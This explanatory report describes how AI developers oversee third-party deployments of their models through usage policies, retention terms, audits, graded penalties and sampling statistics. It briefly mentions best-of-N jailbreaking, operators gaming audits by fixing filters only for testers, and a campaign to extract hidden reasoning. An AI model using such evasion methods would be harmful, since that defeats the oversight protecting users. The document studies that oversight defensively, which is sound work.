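# Monitoring many third-party deployments of one AI system through audits and scorecards

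## Who runs the deployments, and what the developer can see

A company that trains a large AI model seldom runs every product built on it. It sells access to the model, or publishes it for anyone to download, and other businesses use it to build tutoring apps, customer-service bots and coding tools. One model can support thousands of these products. The developer writes rules for all of them, then has to find out whether businesses it does not control are following those rules and decide what to do about the ones that aren't. Some of those businesses will learn what the checks look like and follow the rules only when they expect a check.

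A small company might build a homework helper for schoolchildren on another developer's model. When a ten-year-old types a question about fractions, the company's software adds its standing instructions (be patient, don't hand over the final answer) and sends all the text to the model's developer, whose computers generate a reply. The developer processes every word of the exchange but has no direct contact with the child. The text may not show that the user is ten, or that the company did not collect ages at sign-up.

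The *developer* is the company that made the model and sets the standards for its use. An *operator* is any independent party that runs a product built on the model, such as the tutoring company, and a *deployment* is the running product. The *prompt* is the text that goes to the model, and the *system instructions* are the operator's standing instructions. The *usage policy* is the developer's published rules on what people may use the model for, and with which safeguards.

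Developers do have rules for the homework helper. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs its Claude models, includes guidelines for products serving minors. In *Updating our Usage Policy*, Anthropic opened its interface to such products, including tutoring, provided that the operator adds safety features and tells users they are dealing with an AI. This leaves the operator to protect the child, whom the developer cannot see. In its guidelines for organizations serving minors, Anthropic (2026) lists age verification, content filtering and monitoring among the measures an operator might take, reasoning that operators best understand how people use their products. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* also calls for extra safeguards.

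OpenAI offers a partial remedy in *Build with child safety in mind*. It encourages operators to include a stable identifier for each end user in their requests, scrambled to hide the user's name and email address. OpenAI can then trace a run of bad requests to one person, but it still doesn't learn that person's age.

### Five forms of deployment

The homework helper, as described, calls the developer's interface, or API, the connection through which one program sends requests to another. By default, OpenAI logs the prompts and answers that pass through its API for up to 30 days to enforce its policies. The developer also runs the model, so it knows exactly which *weights* (the numbers learned in training that define a particular model) produced each answer. It can't see the operator's side of the connection, which includes the screen, the advertising, the sign-up page, and any filter the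 operator applies to an answer before showing it. Because of such filters, the child may not read what the model wrote.

The operator could instead build the helper as a custom chatbot in a store that the developer runs, such as OpenAI's GPT Store. This form of deployment gives the developer the fullest view, because it supplies the interface and the user accounts as well as the model, and holds the system instructions. The developer may also have an estimate of the child's age. OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it would estimate whether a ChatGPT consumer account likely belongs to someone under 18.

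A developer usually sees much less when a cloud provider resells its model. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells many developers' models through a service named Bedrock. It copies each model into accounts that only its own team can enter, so the developer gets neither logs nor prompts. Microsoft similarly promises that OpenAI cannot see the prompts or answers when customers use OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. When Microsoft's systems detect signs of abuse, automated reviewers and sometimes Microsoft employees look at a sample. If the homework helper bought its model this way, OpenAI would see neither the child nor the text. The cloud provider also holds the power to cut off the operator. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may ask a customer to explain suspicious use and may suspend one that breaks the terms or doesn't reply. Under an earlier version of AWS's page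 on abuse detection, AWS could send developers the scores from its automated classifiers, though not the text behind them.

What the developer can see depends on who operates the model and what the contract lets that operator pass on, whichever company sells it. A customer can pay Microsoft for Claude through Azure and still be using a service that Anthropic operates. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* states that Anthropic can review content its safety systems flag, even when the model runs on Azure's machines.

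These contracts can change within months. In June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Bedrock customers who wanted Anthropic's new model had to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. For every earlier model on Bedrock, the text had stayed inside AWS. AWS has since reversed this. According to its *Data retention*, that setting is now a legacy one, AWS shares no content with model makers, and its own staff do the review that Anthropic requires. The arrangement on Google's cloud is less clear. Google Cloud tells customers that Anthropic requires them to enable sharing of Fable 5 data with it, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* tells the same customers that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Anthropic may inspect the data there,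 but neither company says so explicitly.

An *intermediary* is an operator that passes other people's requests directly to the developer's model. Model routers and AI gateways work this way: a business sends all its requests to one address, and the intermediary forwards each to the chosen model. Webber, in *Who holds the keys?*, traces a common version of the chain, in which prompts travel from a customer to an app maker and on to the API provider under the app maker's own access key. The developer gets the text, but it arrives under the intermediary's name. If the homework helper sits behind a router, its questions about fractions come in on the same account as a law firm's contracts. A developer that spots trouble in the stream can close the whole account, innocent customers included, or ask the intermediary to find the culprit. (OpenAI has a rule about approving such businesses.)

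Finally, a *host* runs an openly released model (one whose weights the developer has published for download) on its own servers and sells access to it. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), a framework from a non-profit coalition, describes restricted API access as access without possession of the model, which lets the provider monitor use and cut it off. A developer that publishes the weights loses both abilities, though its usage policy remains as terms in a licence. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers in 2024, 12 of which had released the weights of their flagship models. He found that nobody had tested the legality of enforcing the use restrictions in one common family of licences, and that few people would be paid to enforce them. He still thought such terms deterred some people, since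 most companies are not bad actors.

The table shows the usual arrangement for each form of deployment. A contract can change almost any entry, and a cloud service that the developer runs itself is closer to the first column than the third.

| What the developer can observe | App on the developer's interface | Chatbot in the developer's store | Resale through a cloud provider | Intermediary | Host running open weights |
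|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Yes, for a limited time | Yes | Usually not; the cloud provider can | Yes, under the intermediary's account | No |
| System instructions | Yes, inside each request | Yes | Usually not | Yes, but often not whose they are | No |
| User interface | Only by visiting the product | Yes | Only by visiting the product | Only after finding out which product it is | Only by visiting the product |
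| Users' age | No | An estimate, on some accounts | No | No | No |
| Human review of text | By the developer's staff | By the developer's staff | By the cloud provider's staff | By the developer's staff | None by the developer |
| Exact weights | Known | Known | Known on delivery; the cloud provider runs the copy | Known for requests that arrive | Unknown |
| **What it can switch off** | The operator's account | The single chatbot | Little directly; the cloud provider suspends customers | The intermediary's account, with everyone behind it | Nothing |

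### What agreements not to retain data take away

Even the first column applies only if the developer keeps the text for a while, and many businesses pay for an arrangement in which it doesn't. Under *zero data retention*, as OpenAI describes it in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request, and its staff cannot read them. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception. Automated checks still run, but they examine each exchange separately.

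With zero retention, the developer has no stored conversations to compare, so it can miss misuse that only shows across many requests. Anthropic's example of such misuse is *best-of-N jailbreaking*, a known attack in which the attacker keeps varying a prompt until one version works. One account on the homework helper might send two hundred slightly reworded versions of a request that the model ought to refuse, and any one of them might pass for clumsy curiosity. Auditors also have no past conversations to check when a complaint comes in. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

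OpenAI tells operators, such as the homework helper's, not to process the personal data of children under 13 unless they have zero data retention in place. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it leaves OpenAI with the fewest records to review from the deployments with the youngest users.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI looked for a way around the trade-off. Anthropic first required retention for its most capable models, designated in *Covered Models*, with a default minimum of 30 days on every platform. OpenAI responded with a plan to keep zero retention for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two approaches. In OpenAI's design, Private Safety Processing, automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges held in storage the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only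 the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic then announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Its flags go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. While Anthropic builds the system, it is letting eligible customers use some covered models without retention.

Both designs suit a bank that worries about a rogue employee or a stolen password, because the bank wants to catch the culprit as much as the developer does. They suit the homework helper less well if its operator is at fault, because the suspect is then the one who can read the evidence. OpenAI would still know the alert's type and severity.

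Customers with zero-retention terms are still subject to oversight. Anthropic applies its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, whatever the storage terms. OpenAI reserves the right to restore retention and human review of flagged content for particular customers when it needs to investigate severe risks. But it gives those customers written notice in advance, so an operator can be more careful once logging starts.

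### Conduct and fidelity

A developer can check a deployment against two different standards. Under the *conduct* standard, the use must be permitted and properly safeguarded. For the homework helper, the developer would check whether the app keeps out users it isn't meant for, handles a question about self-harm responsibly, and tells children that they are talking to a machine. Much of this depends on the sign-up page and the audience rather than the text, so someone has to use the product to check it. The standard can also vary between operators. Klyman pointed out that companies may negotiate private contracts allowing uses that the public policy forbids, so an outsider may report as a violation a use that the developer has agreed to.

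*Fidelity* concerns whether the operator is serving the promised model correctly. Suppose the homework helper buys its answers from a host that advertises a well-known open model. The host might run a smaller model under that name, or a compressed copy that costs less and gets more sums wrong. Serving a different or degraded model under the promised model's name is called *model substitution*. It can happen by accident, because a badly configured server can also spoil a model's answers. The natural check, which requires no knowledge about children, is to send the same questions to the host and to a *reference deployment*, the developer's own service, and compare the answers.

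Passing one check is little evidence of passing the other. The homework helper could serve the right weights to nine-year-olds with no safeguards, and a scrupulous tutoring site could unknowingly run a bad copy. When the developer runs the model itself, it already knows which weights answered the requests it received, so its main worry is conduct. When a host runs the model, the developer has to worry about both, and it starts with no logs for either.

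### Audits, scorecards, penalties and gaming

An *audit* is a check of one deployment against a stated standard, using tests, documents or logs. To audit the homework helper, a tester might open an account as a ten-year-old would, ask a prepared list of questions, some innocent and some not, and mark the replies against written criteria. The developer might also ask the operator to describe its age check, or read any retained logs it has.

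Any such test will make mistakes. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of compliant deployments it flags, and its *power* is the probability that it flags a deployment that violates the standard. Stricter marking will flag more of the homework helpers that violate the standard, but also more of those that comply.

Once the developer has run the same tests on many homework helpers, it can publish or keep a *scorecard*, a set of measured results that rates deployments on the same scale. One column might show the share of risky questions each app handled properly, and another whether the app disclosed that it uses AI. *Graded penalties* are sanctions that rise with the gravity or repetition of a violation, from warning to termination. The operator of a homework helper that lacked its AI notice might get a letter and a deadline, and might lose access to the model after ignoring three letters.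 Google Cloud uses graded penalties for its own customers. Its staff may first ask a customer for an explanation, and customers who don't fix the problem, or whose abuse is severe or recurring, face suspension or termination.

Scores and penalties give the operator a reason to improve, but also a reason for *gaming*, which is improving the audited result without improving the conduct it is meant to measure. After a poor score, the homework helper's owner could fix the filter for every child who uses the app. Or he could work out which questions the testers ask and which accounts look like theirs, and fix the filter only for those, which might raise the score just as much.

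## What the developer's rules let it check and punish

Before deciding whether to fix his filter for everyone or only for the testers, the homework helper's owner might reread what he agreed to when he signed up. Policies and contracts set out what the developer may do to him and what he owes it. They give the developer surprisingly little right to inspect an operator's business. They are weak evidence of what happens in practice, since a company can hold a power for years without using it.

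### OpenAI's route from app review to monitoring

OpenAI has tried both checking apps before they launch and monitoring them afterwards. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when OpenAI was ruling on one kind of app at a time. The earliest entry concerns tweet and Instagram generators, which OpenAI did not permit. In March 2021 it added detailed case-by-case requirements. By November it was keeping a list of uses that it almost always approved, and in March 2022 it reorganised the document around App Review, which required a company to submit its app, such as a homework helper, and wait for an answer.

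OpenAI then dropped most of this in about two weeks. On 25 October 2022 it told operators that they still had to submit their apps but could launch without waiting, as long as they complied with its policies. On 9 November it stopped requiring them to register at all, and announced that it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. The changelog gives no reason for either step beyond a phrase about an "outcomes-based approach", and no figures on how many apps OpenAI had reviewed, how many it had turned down or how long people waited. Such figures would have made for a valuable before-and-after comparison, because the same company ran both systems on the same sort of product.

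OpenAI kept rewriting its rules after that, but no later entry brings back review for ordinary apps. In October 2026 it brought back approval for services that let third parties directly access its models. From 20 November 2026, anyone who runs such a service must first obtain the company's review and approval. An app doesn't need approval merely because it uses a model to power its own features, so the homework helper is exempt, but the router it may buy its answers through needs approval. The exemption covers only the approval rule, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) points out, so the app must still follow the rest of the policy.

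The boundary could be hard to draw. A tutoring app that adds one line of instructions and forwards whatever the child types gives its users nearly direct access. OpenAI's policy doesn't define "directly" in a way that would settle the case.

OpenAI's policy also doesn't list what an approved intermediary must do, and neither does the company's summary of the change, *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026). The duties described here come from press reports. According to EconoTimes, an approved intermediary must have safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate possible abuse, deal with the problems it finds and enforce the rules consistently in everything it runs. Sina's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026) attributes a similar but shorter list to a company statement: matching safeguards, investigation of violations and coordinated enforcement. Neither report includes how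 quickly an intermediary must act or whether it must hand over a customer's name. Intermediaries that already have written permission may not have to apply again, since OpenAI says express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply.

A single approval can cover a large amount of traffic. OpenRouter, which routes requests to more than 400 models, handled about 115 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in the week ending 6 September 2026. In *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*, 一色 (2026) calculated this figure from the company's public charts and put the total a year earlier at 4.9 trillion. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for 12.9 trillion of the week's tokens.

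In effect, the rule makes the intermediary police its customers on OpenAI's behalf. The intermediary knows which customer sent each request, so it can tell the homework helper from the law firms, which OpenAI can't. But it also earns money from every customer it might have to cut off, so OpenAI would be unwise to trust its enforcement without checking.

OpenAI also requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for access to its models with stronger cyber capabilities. For cyber access, a customer has to file an intake form and wait for a decision. Under the programme's terms, OpenAI makes that decision even if the customer will use the models through Amazon Bedrock under a separate agreement. A developer can therefore still decide who gets access when customers buy through a cloud provider, though it usually can't see the text. Applicants must also be willing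 to answer further questions before and after they get access, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber*. OpenAI concedes there that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

### What the contracts let a developer inspect

The developer's right to inspect an ordinary operator is mostly a right to read its traffic. Under the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI may use a customer's prompts and answers to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. The clauses on customers' duties, suspension and termination give OpenAI no right to examine an operator's app from the inside or demand its records. The agreement's clause on audit reports lets the customer ask once a year for independent auditors' findings on OpenAI's own security.

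OpenAI can open an account on the homework helper, as anyone can, and see whether the sign-up page asks for an age. To learn how many nine-year-olds the age check turned away last month, it has to ask the operator. He may well answer, because OpenAI can suspend customers who break its policies and he doesn't want to be suspected of breaking them. But this only puts pressure on him, and a stubborn operator could still refuse to answer or a dishonest one could give a false number.

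Different rules apply to chatbots in OpenAI's own store. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), anyone who shares a custom chatbot grants the company a licence to use, test, store and copy it, though the licence doesn't mention audits. OpenAI may also remove the chatbot at any time, for any reason, without notice. It reserves the right to review outside applications that connect to ChatGPT but disclaims any obligation to do so. OpenAI's *Plugin terms* also let it remove an app for any reason.

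The rules give outsiders less basis for checking deployments. OpenAI's 2026 usage policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't define it, though OpenAI does allow model evaluation and benchmarking within limits. A journalist who poses as a ten-year-old and asks the homework helper about self-harm is doing unsolicited safety testing. OpenAI might welcome the result, but it would still have grounds to object.

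Anthropic has also tightened its terms. On 8 October 2026 it announced a new version of its usage policy, to take effect on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Anthropic now forbids reselling subscriptions through third-party proxies and misrepresenting a product or its end users when building Claude into another service. If the second ban covers statements made to Anthropic, it matters a lot for audits, because an owner who described a children's homework helper as a tool for adults would break a rule by the description alone, and Anthropic wouldn't have to prove that any child was harmed. The policy also applies to customers who buy through cloud platforms and authorised resellers.

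The table compares these terms with those of Google Cloud and AWS, which resell other developers' models. A dash means the point is unresolved, and the company may still have that power.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | AWS (Bedrock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Intermediaries, national security and law enforcement uses, cyber access; ordinary apps exempt | Resellers need authorisation | — | OpenAI's approval for its cyber programme |
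| Required safeguards for sensitive uses | Human review of automated high-stakes actions; a licensed professional's involvement in tools for licensed advice | Safety features and an AI notice in products for minors | — | — |
| Inspection and records | May read retained traffic and test store chatbots; cyber customers must answer questions; no general right to operators' records in the clauses described above | May review content that its systems flag | May ask for an explanation; customers must enable data sharing for Anthropic's Fable 5 | May ask for an explanation of suspicious use |
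| Named penalties | Delayed answers, blocked end user, loss of a model, removal of a chatbot, suspension, termination | Warning, limits on speed and volume, suspension, termination | Suspension, termination | Suspension |
| Notice | "Reasonable efforts" before suspension; 30 days to put right a material breach before termination; none for store chatbots | A warning is possible | A request for an explanation may come first | A request for an explanation may come first |
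| Appeal | Yes | — | — | — |
| Published scoring method | None in the documents described here | — | — | — |

OpenAI's safeguards for sensitive uses show why the last row matters. Its *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as education, housing and medicine. The 2026 version extends the ban to "actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or access to services. If the homework helper began placing children in remedial classes, a person would probably have to review each placement.

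OpenAI's policy sets no minimum for what counts as review. A teacher might spend ten minutes on each child's placement or click "approve" on three hundred in a morning. An auditor would have to invent a minimum before scoring operators on this rule. Most of the policy has the same gap. It lists what operators may not do, but sets no pass mark, test questions or number of failures that would trigger a penalty.

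### The steps of a penalty

A developer could grade its penalties in seven steps. Each step appears in at least one company's terms, but only OpenAI's terms include nearly all of them.

| Step | What it would mean for the homework helper | Whose terms name it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | An email about the violations | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Required fix | A deadline for putting the fault right | OpenAI, Google Cloud |
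| Rate limit | Fewer questions answered per minute | Anthropic |
| Loss of a feature | No access to one model, while others still work | OpenAI |
| Suspension | No answers until further notice | All four |
| Termination | The end of the contract | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud |
| Conditional return | Answers resume after the developer verifies the fix | OpenAI |

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for operators, gives the most detailed account of how the steps fit together. It still describes the process for GPT-5, although its sample code calls a later model. Automated classifiers sort each request by risk. If they repeatedly rate an operator's requests as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the operator loses access to the model.

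OpenAI has separate steps for individual users. When someone looks suspicious, it may hold back the answer while it runs extra checks, then either release the answer or stop the request. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that person's scrambled identifier from its models. It expects the operator to stop the person from opening a new account, and an operator with repeated violations can lose access for its whole organisation.

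OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier, so a teenager whose chemistry questions trigger the classifier could lose access permanently. But if OpenAI suspends an operator, such as the company that sold her the app, it will make reasonable efforts under the Services Agreement to restore access once it has verified that the problem is resolved. OpenAI offers a general appeal against mistaken enforcement, but it isn't clear what a successful appeal would achieve for a blocked identifier.

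This detailed sequence also covers only a small part of the usage policy. OpenAI describes it as a way to halt hazardous information, and the blocks on individuals currently concern risky biology and chemistry. Classifiers can look for these dangers because they appear in the text. The policy has no comparable timetable for an operator that skips its age check or forgets to tell children they're talking to a machine.

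Everything else falls under the operator's contract, which sets different timelines for termination and suspension. OpenAI may end the agreement if a customer commits a material breach and fails to fix it within thirty days of written notice. It may suspend the service much sooner, for any violation of the agreement or its policies. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice first, but may suspend without notice where necessary. An operator could therefore be offline on the second day of the thirty it has to fix a breach, and for a small business the suspension might do more harm than the termination.

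None of these terms lists a fine, but a violation can still cost the operator money. If OpenAI terminates the agreement, any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment is due immediately. The operator must also cover third-party claims that arise from its application or from use in breach of the agreement, and the contract's cap on liability doesn't apply to that duty. Because spending commitments differ, two operators with identical violations could lose very different sums.

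Because OpenAI can go straight to suspension, its steps are options rather than a fixed scale. Anthropic's four sanctions, as iXBT lists them, have no stated order or triggers either. Google Cloud reserves its harsher measures for severe or recurring abuse, which leaves someone to judge what is severe. A developer can defend the vagueness. If it announced that the third failed test brings suspension, some operators would budget for two. But operators can't tell whether they have been treated like their competitors, and neither can anybody else. (How large and how likely a penalty must be to deter anyone is a question for economic models.)

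OpenRouter, an intermediary, recently used several of the middle steps against the companies that host the models it offers. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, the security company Dragos sent two million test prompts through OpenRouter, each containing a unique tracking link or a decoy password. Strangers then tried to use the decoys. OpenRouter removed three hosts (Together AI, Phala and Novita) and, as a precaution, withdrew its zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which hosts offer particular models. Endpoints must pass validation to regain the label, and OpenRouter plans to run Dragos's test permanently. A host that loses the label loses its privacy-minded customers but keeps the rest of its business, so withdrawing the label is a more proportionate threat than expulsion when the evidence against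 a host is weak.

### Approval before launch or monitoring afterwards

The argument for requiring approval before launch is that it can catch faults before they cause harm. If the homework helper launches without an age check, children can use it from the first day, and monitoring may never reveal the fault because it doesn't show up in the text being monitored. A reviewer could find it by asking to see the sign-up page. Approval also creates a record of how the owner described his product. If he calls it an app for adults and then advertises it in primary schools, the developer can penalise the false statement without first deciding what the policy means by "age-appropriate".

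The objection to reviewing every applicant is that it takes a lot of time and mostly burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 10,000 operators apply, 2% of them would break the rules, and a two-hour review catches half of those. The developer spends 20,000 hours, about ten years of one person's work, to stop 100 bad apps, or 200 hours for each. If every application takes a week, 9,800 honest operators lose a week of business. These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them as long as violators are rare and reviewers make mistakes. PIRG, a consumer group, tested developers' sign-up processes, and its findings give some idea of how much developers now ask of new customers.

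Approval can also become outdated, because an operator can change its system instructions the day after it passes. The OpenRouter case involved faults that no review before approval would have caught. Phala reported that an attacker had broken into one of its servers around 21 October, and an earlier review could not have found that break-in. Together AI's leak began when a coding agent exposed a password.

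Monitoring checks what operators do rather than what they promise, and it doesn't delay honest operators. Its weakness is that someone may be hurt before the developer detects a problem. Novita admitted that a configuration error had sent some requests to another company's servers for more than five months, from 28 May to 11 November. Monitoring also depends on how much of the traffic the developer can see, and in some forms of deployment it can't see any.

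Monitoring has a mixed record even where the developer can see the activity well. Infobae (2026) recounts OpenAI's description of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which a rival could use as training material. The activity began quietly on 1 July 2026 and surged on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 suspicious requests. OpenAI had shut it down by 28 July. Supporters of monitoring can cite this response within three days of the surge, but the activity had already gone on for three weeks before the surge. Approving accounts individually might not have worked better against people who could open thousands of them. Still, monitoring led OpenAI to tighten its registration controls as part of its response.

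Neither application forms nor monitoring for patterns over time is fast enough to prevent some harms, because a single answer does the damage. OpenAI's delayed responses are meant to address this by running a check after the question and before the answer. The check can stop the system from giving out a dangerous recipe, but it can't detect that a user asking about fractions is nine years old.

OpenAI's current mix of the two approaches looks defensible given the work involved. If it had 50 intermediaries to approve and spent 40 hours on each, that would take 2,000 hours, a tenth of the effort of reviewing every app in the earlier example, and each decision would affect far more traffic. Prior approval also makes sense for cyber models, where one bad customer could do a great deal of damage. The homework helper is too ordinary for OpenAI to review in advance, and its most likely faults won't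 be visible in the traffic, so the remaining option is to test the app itself.

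## How many tests it takes to judge one deployment, or thousands

Suppose the homework helper mishandles 1% of risky questions, for instance by replying to a mention of self-harm without suggesting anywhere to get help. A tester who asks twenty risky questions has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one bad answer.

### The chance of catching a violation

Call the share of risky questions that the app mishandles p. Each question then has a probability of 1 − p of getting a good answer. If the tests are independent, so that one result doesn't alter the odds of another, the chance of n good answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester therefore sees at least one violation with probability

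1 − (1 − p)^n

If a deployment's violation rate is 1%, 100 tests give an auditor a 63% chance of seeing at least one violation. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 tests, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is at most 0.05. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a 95% chance takes 2,995 tests at a violation rate of 0.1%, and 29,956 at 0.01%.

The number of tests is always close to 3 divided by p, and the same rule gives an upper limit on the violation rate when every test passes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a complication they had not seen in n operations could still have a true rate as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 300 tests without a violation only show that the homework helper's rate is probably below about 1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated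 Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies such rates by the number of requests to get expected failures. If children ask the app 20,000 risky questions a year, a 1% rate means 200 bad answers, and an app with that rate still has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 300 tests.

Whether 300 tests are enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur calculates that a regulator needs 915 clean tests if they start out undecided between a rate of 1% and a rate of 0.5%, and consider clearing an unsafe system a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one.

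Whether a single failure counts as a violation depends on the developer's standard. If the developer forbids something absolutely, such as sexual content for children, one failure is a violation. But if it tolerates mistakes on 1% of risky questions, one bad answer isn't enough to condemn an app, though researchers used that test in a survey of custom chatbots in OpenAI's store. An app right at the 1% limit has an 87% chance of at least one failure in 200 questions, and a longer test makes that more likely. One failure in 520 tests favours a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%, since the higher rate would produce about five failures on average.

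A cutoff works better. If the developer flags any app with five or more failures in 200 questions, it will flag about 5% of apps that fail at the tolerated 1% rate and about 90% of apps that fail at 4%. (Sequential tests, which stop once the evidence is strong enough, can reduce the number of questions.)

### Error margins on scores

Suppose the developer wants to publish scores as well as flag violators. It asks two operators' deployments 200 questions each, and one handles 95% of them properly while the other handles 97%. The difference between ten failures and six could easily be luck.

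*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing a *standard error* with every score, which measures how much the score would typically vary if the tester drew a fresh set of similar questions. For a score s on n pass-or-fail questions, it is √(s(1 − s)/n). For the operator who scored 95%, it is 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so his runs from about 92% to 98%, and his rival's from about 95% to 99%.

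To compare the two operators, the developer squares their standard errors, adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of about 2 points for the gap between them. The interval for the gap runs from −1.8 to +5.8 points. It includes zero, so the developer can't tell which operator is better. The developer would need about 1,500 questions for each operator to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point gap.

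Giving both operators the same questions and comparing their results question by question, as Miller advises, can reduce the number of questions needed, because a hard question then lowers both scores. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, about 770 questions are enough to detect the gap between them. With only 200, the gap would still be within the margin of error.

Comparing many operators on one scorecard also produces false differences. A hundred operators form 4,950 pairs, and if all were equally good, about 250 pairs would still differ "significantly" at the usual 5% threshold. A developer that publishes a ranking without correcting for this will probably reward some operators for luck. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, makes the correction across every pair, including pairs an analyst might prefer to leave out.

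### Five thousand deployments

Suppose the developer runs its 200-question test on 5,000 deployments, of which 200 violate the standard. The test flags 90% of violating deployments and 5% of compliant ones. The developer then gives every flagged deployment a second, independent test that is equally accurate.

| | Violators | Compliant operators | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deployments | 200 | 4,800 | — |
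| Flags after the first test | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Flags after both tests | 162 | 12 | 93% |

Most of the first round's flags are wrong. Compliant operators outnumber violators by 24 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among violators. If the developer suspended every operator it flagged, it would suspend 240 compliant operators along with 180 violators.

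The second test fixes most of this with 84,000 questions, compared with a million in the first round. But it misses 18 more violators, on top of the 20 that the first test missed.

Parry, Easterbrook and Sands (2017), in *One or two serological assay testing strategy*, worked through the same problem for hepatitis to inform World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines. WHO recommended a single antibody or antigen test in most settings, partly because patients who test positive need a further test for the virus itself before they start treatment. A developer could follow the same principle. One flag is enough to send a warning email or ask for an explanation, since an innocent operator loses little by answering, but the developer should test again before suspending a deployment.

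Even two tests can be too few when violators are very rare. If only 20 of the 5,000 deployments broke the standard, two rounds would leave about 16 correct flags and 12 wrong ones. WHO (2023) similarly warns that an HIV diagnosis based on two tests becomes considerably less reliable once fewer than 5% of tests come back positive.

A developer improving the first test should reduce false alarms before raising power. Raising the power from 90% to 100% would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 43% to 45%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would increase it to 79%. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives an extreme medical example, a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Every positive is correct if the test never gives a false alarm, but only 4.9% are correct if it gives one per 13,000 healthy people.

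The developer also has to estimate its false-alarm rate by testing deployments it already knows are compliant. The rule of three applies here too, so if 60 compliant deployments all pass, the false-alarm rate could still be 5%.

The 93% figure holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Parry and colleagues made the same assumption but doubted that it would hold in practice. For example, the homework helper might answer every worrying message by telling the child to speak to a teacher, and the marking instructions might wrongly count that as a failure. It would then fail the second test for the same reason. If half of the 240 false alarms had causes like this that carried over to the second test, only 56% of the operators who failed twice would be violators. The second test should therefore use new questions and a different grader, and preferably another kind of evidence, such as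 the operator's records.

### Choosing which deployments to test

Few developers will want to audit all 5,000 deployments. Suppose the developer can run 500 audits. If it chooses deployments at random, it should expect to find about 20 violators (ignoring testing errors for now).

The developer can do better with *stratified sampling*, which divides the deployments into groups and samples each one separately. This guarantees some coverage of small but important groups, such as apps for children. With *risk-weighted sampling*, the developer also samples more heavily from the groups that worry it most. Suppose 1,000 deployments have drawn complaints or serve children, and 150 of them are violators. The other 4,000 contain the remaining 50. If the developer runs 400 audits on the risky group and 100 on the rest, it should find about 61 violators, three times as many as before.

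The developer has to weight its results because it audited risky deployments at a higher rate than the others. Without weighting, 61 violators in 500 audits would suggest a violation rate of 12%, which is too high. Each audit in the risky group represents 2.5 deployments, and each audit elsewhere represents 40. On average, the weighted total equals the true number of violators, 200. Any single estimate will be rough, though, because one extra violator among the 100 ordinary audits adds 40 to the total.

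It would find still more violators, about 75, if it used all 500 audits on the risky group. But then it would learn nothing about the other 4,000 deployments, whose operators would have little to fear. It might also never discover a new kind of violation that its idea of risk leaves out.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces the same choice and uses two separate programmes. One audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, stratified by income and other features, to estimate how much tax people underreport. The other targets suspicious returns to collect unpaid tax. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year. Always picking the returns that a model rated most suspicious uncovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million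 for random selection. It also meant auditing fewer honest taxpayers. But the resulting estimate of average underreporting across the population was off by 16%. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut that error to 6%.

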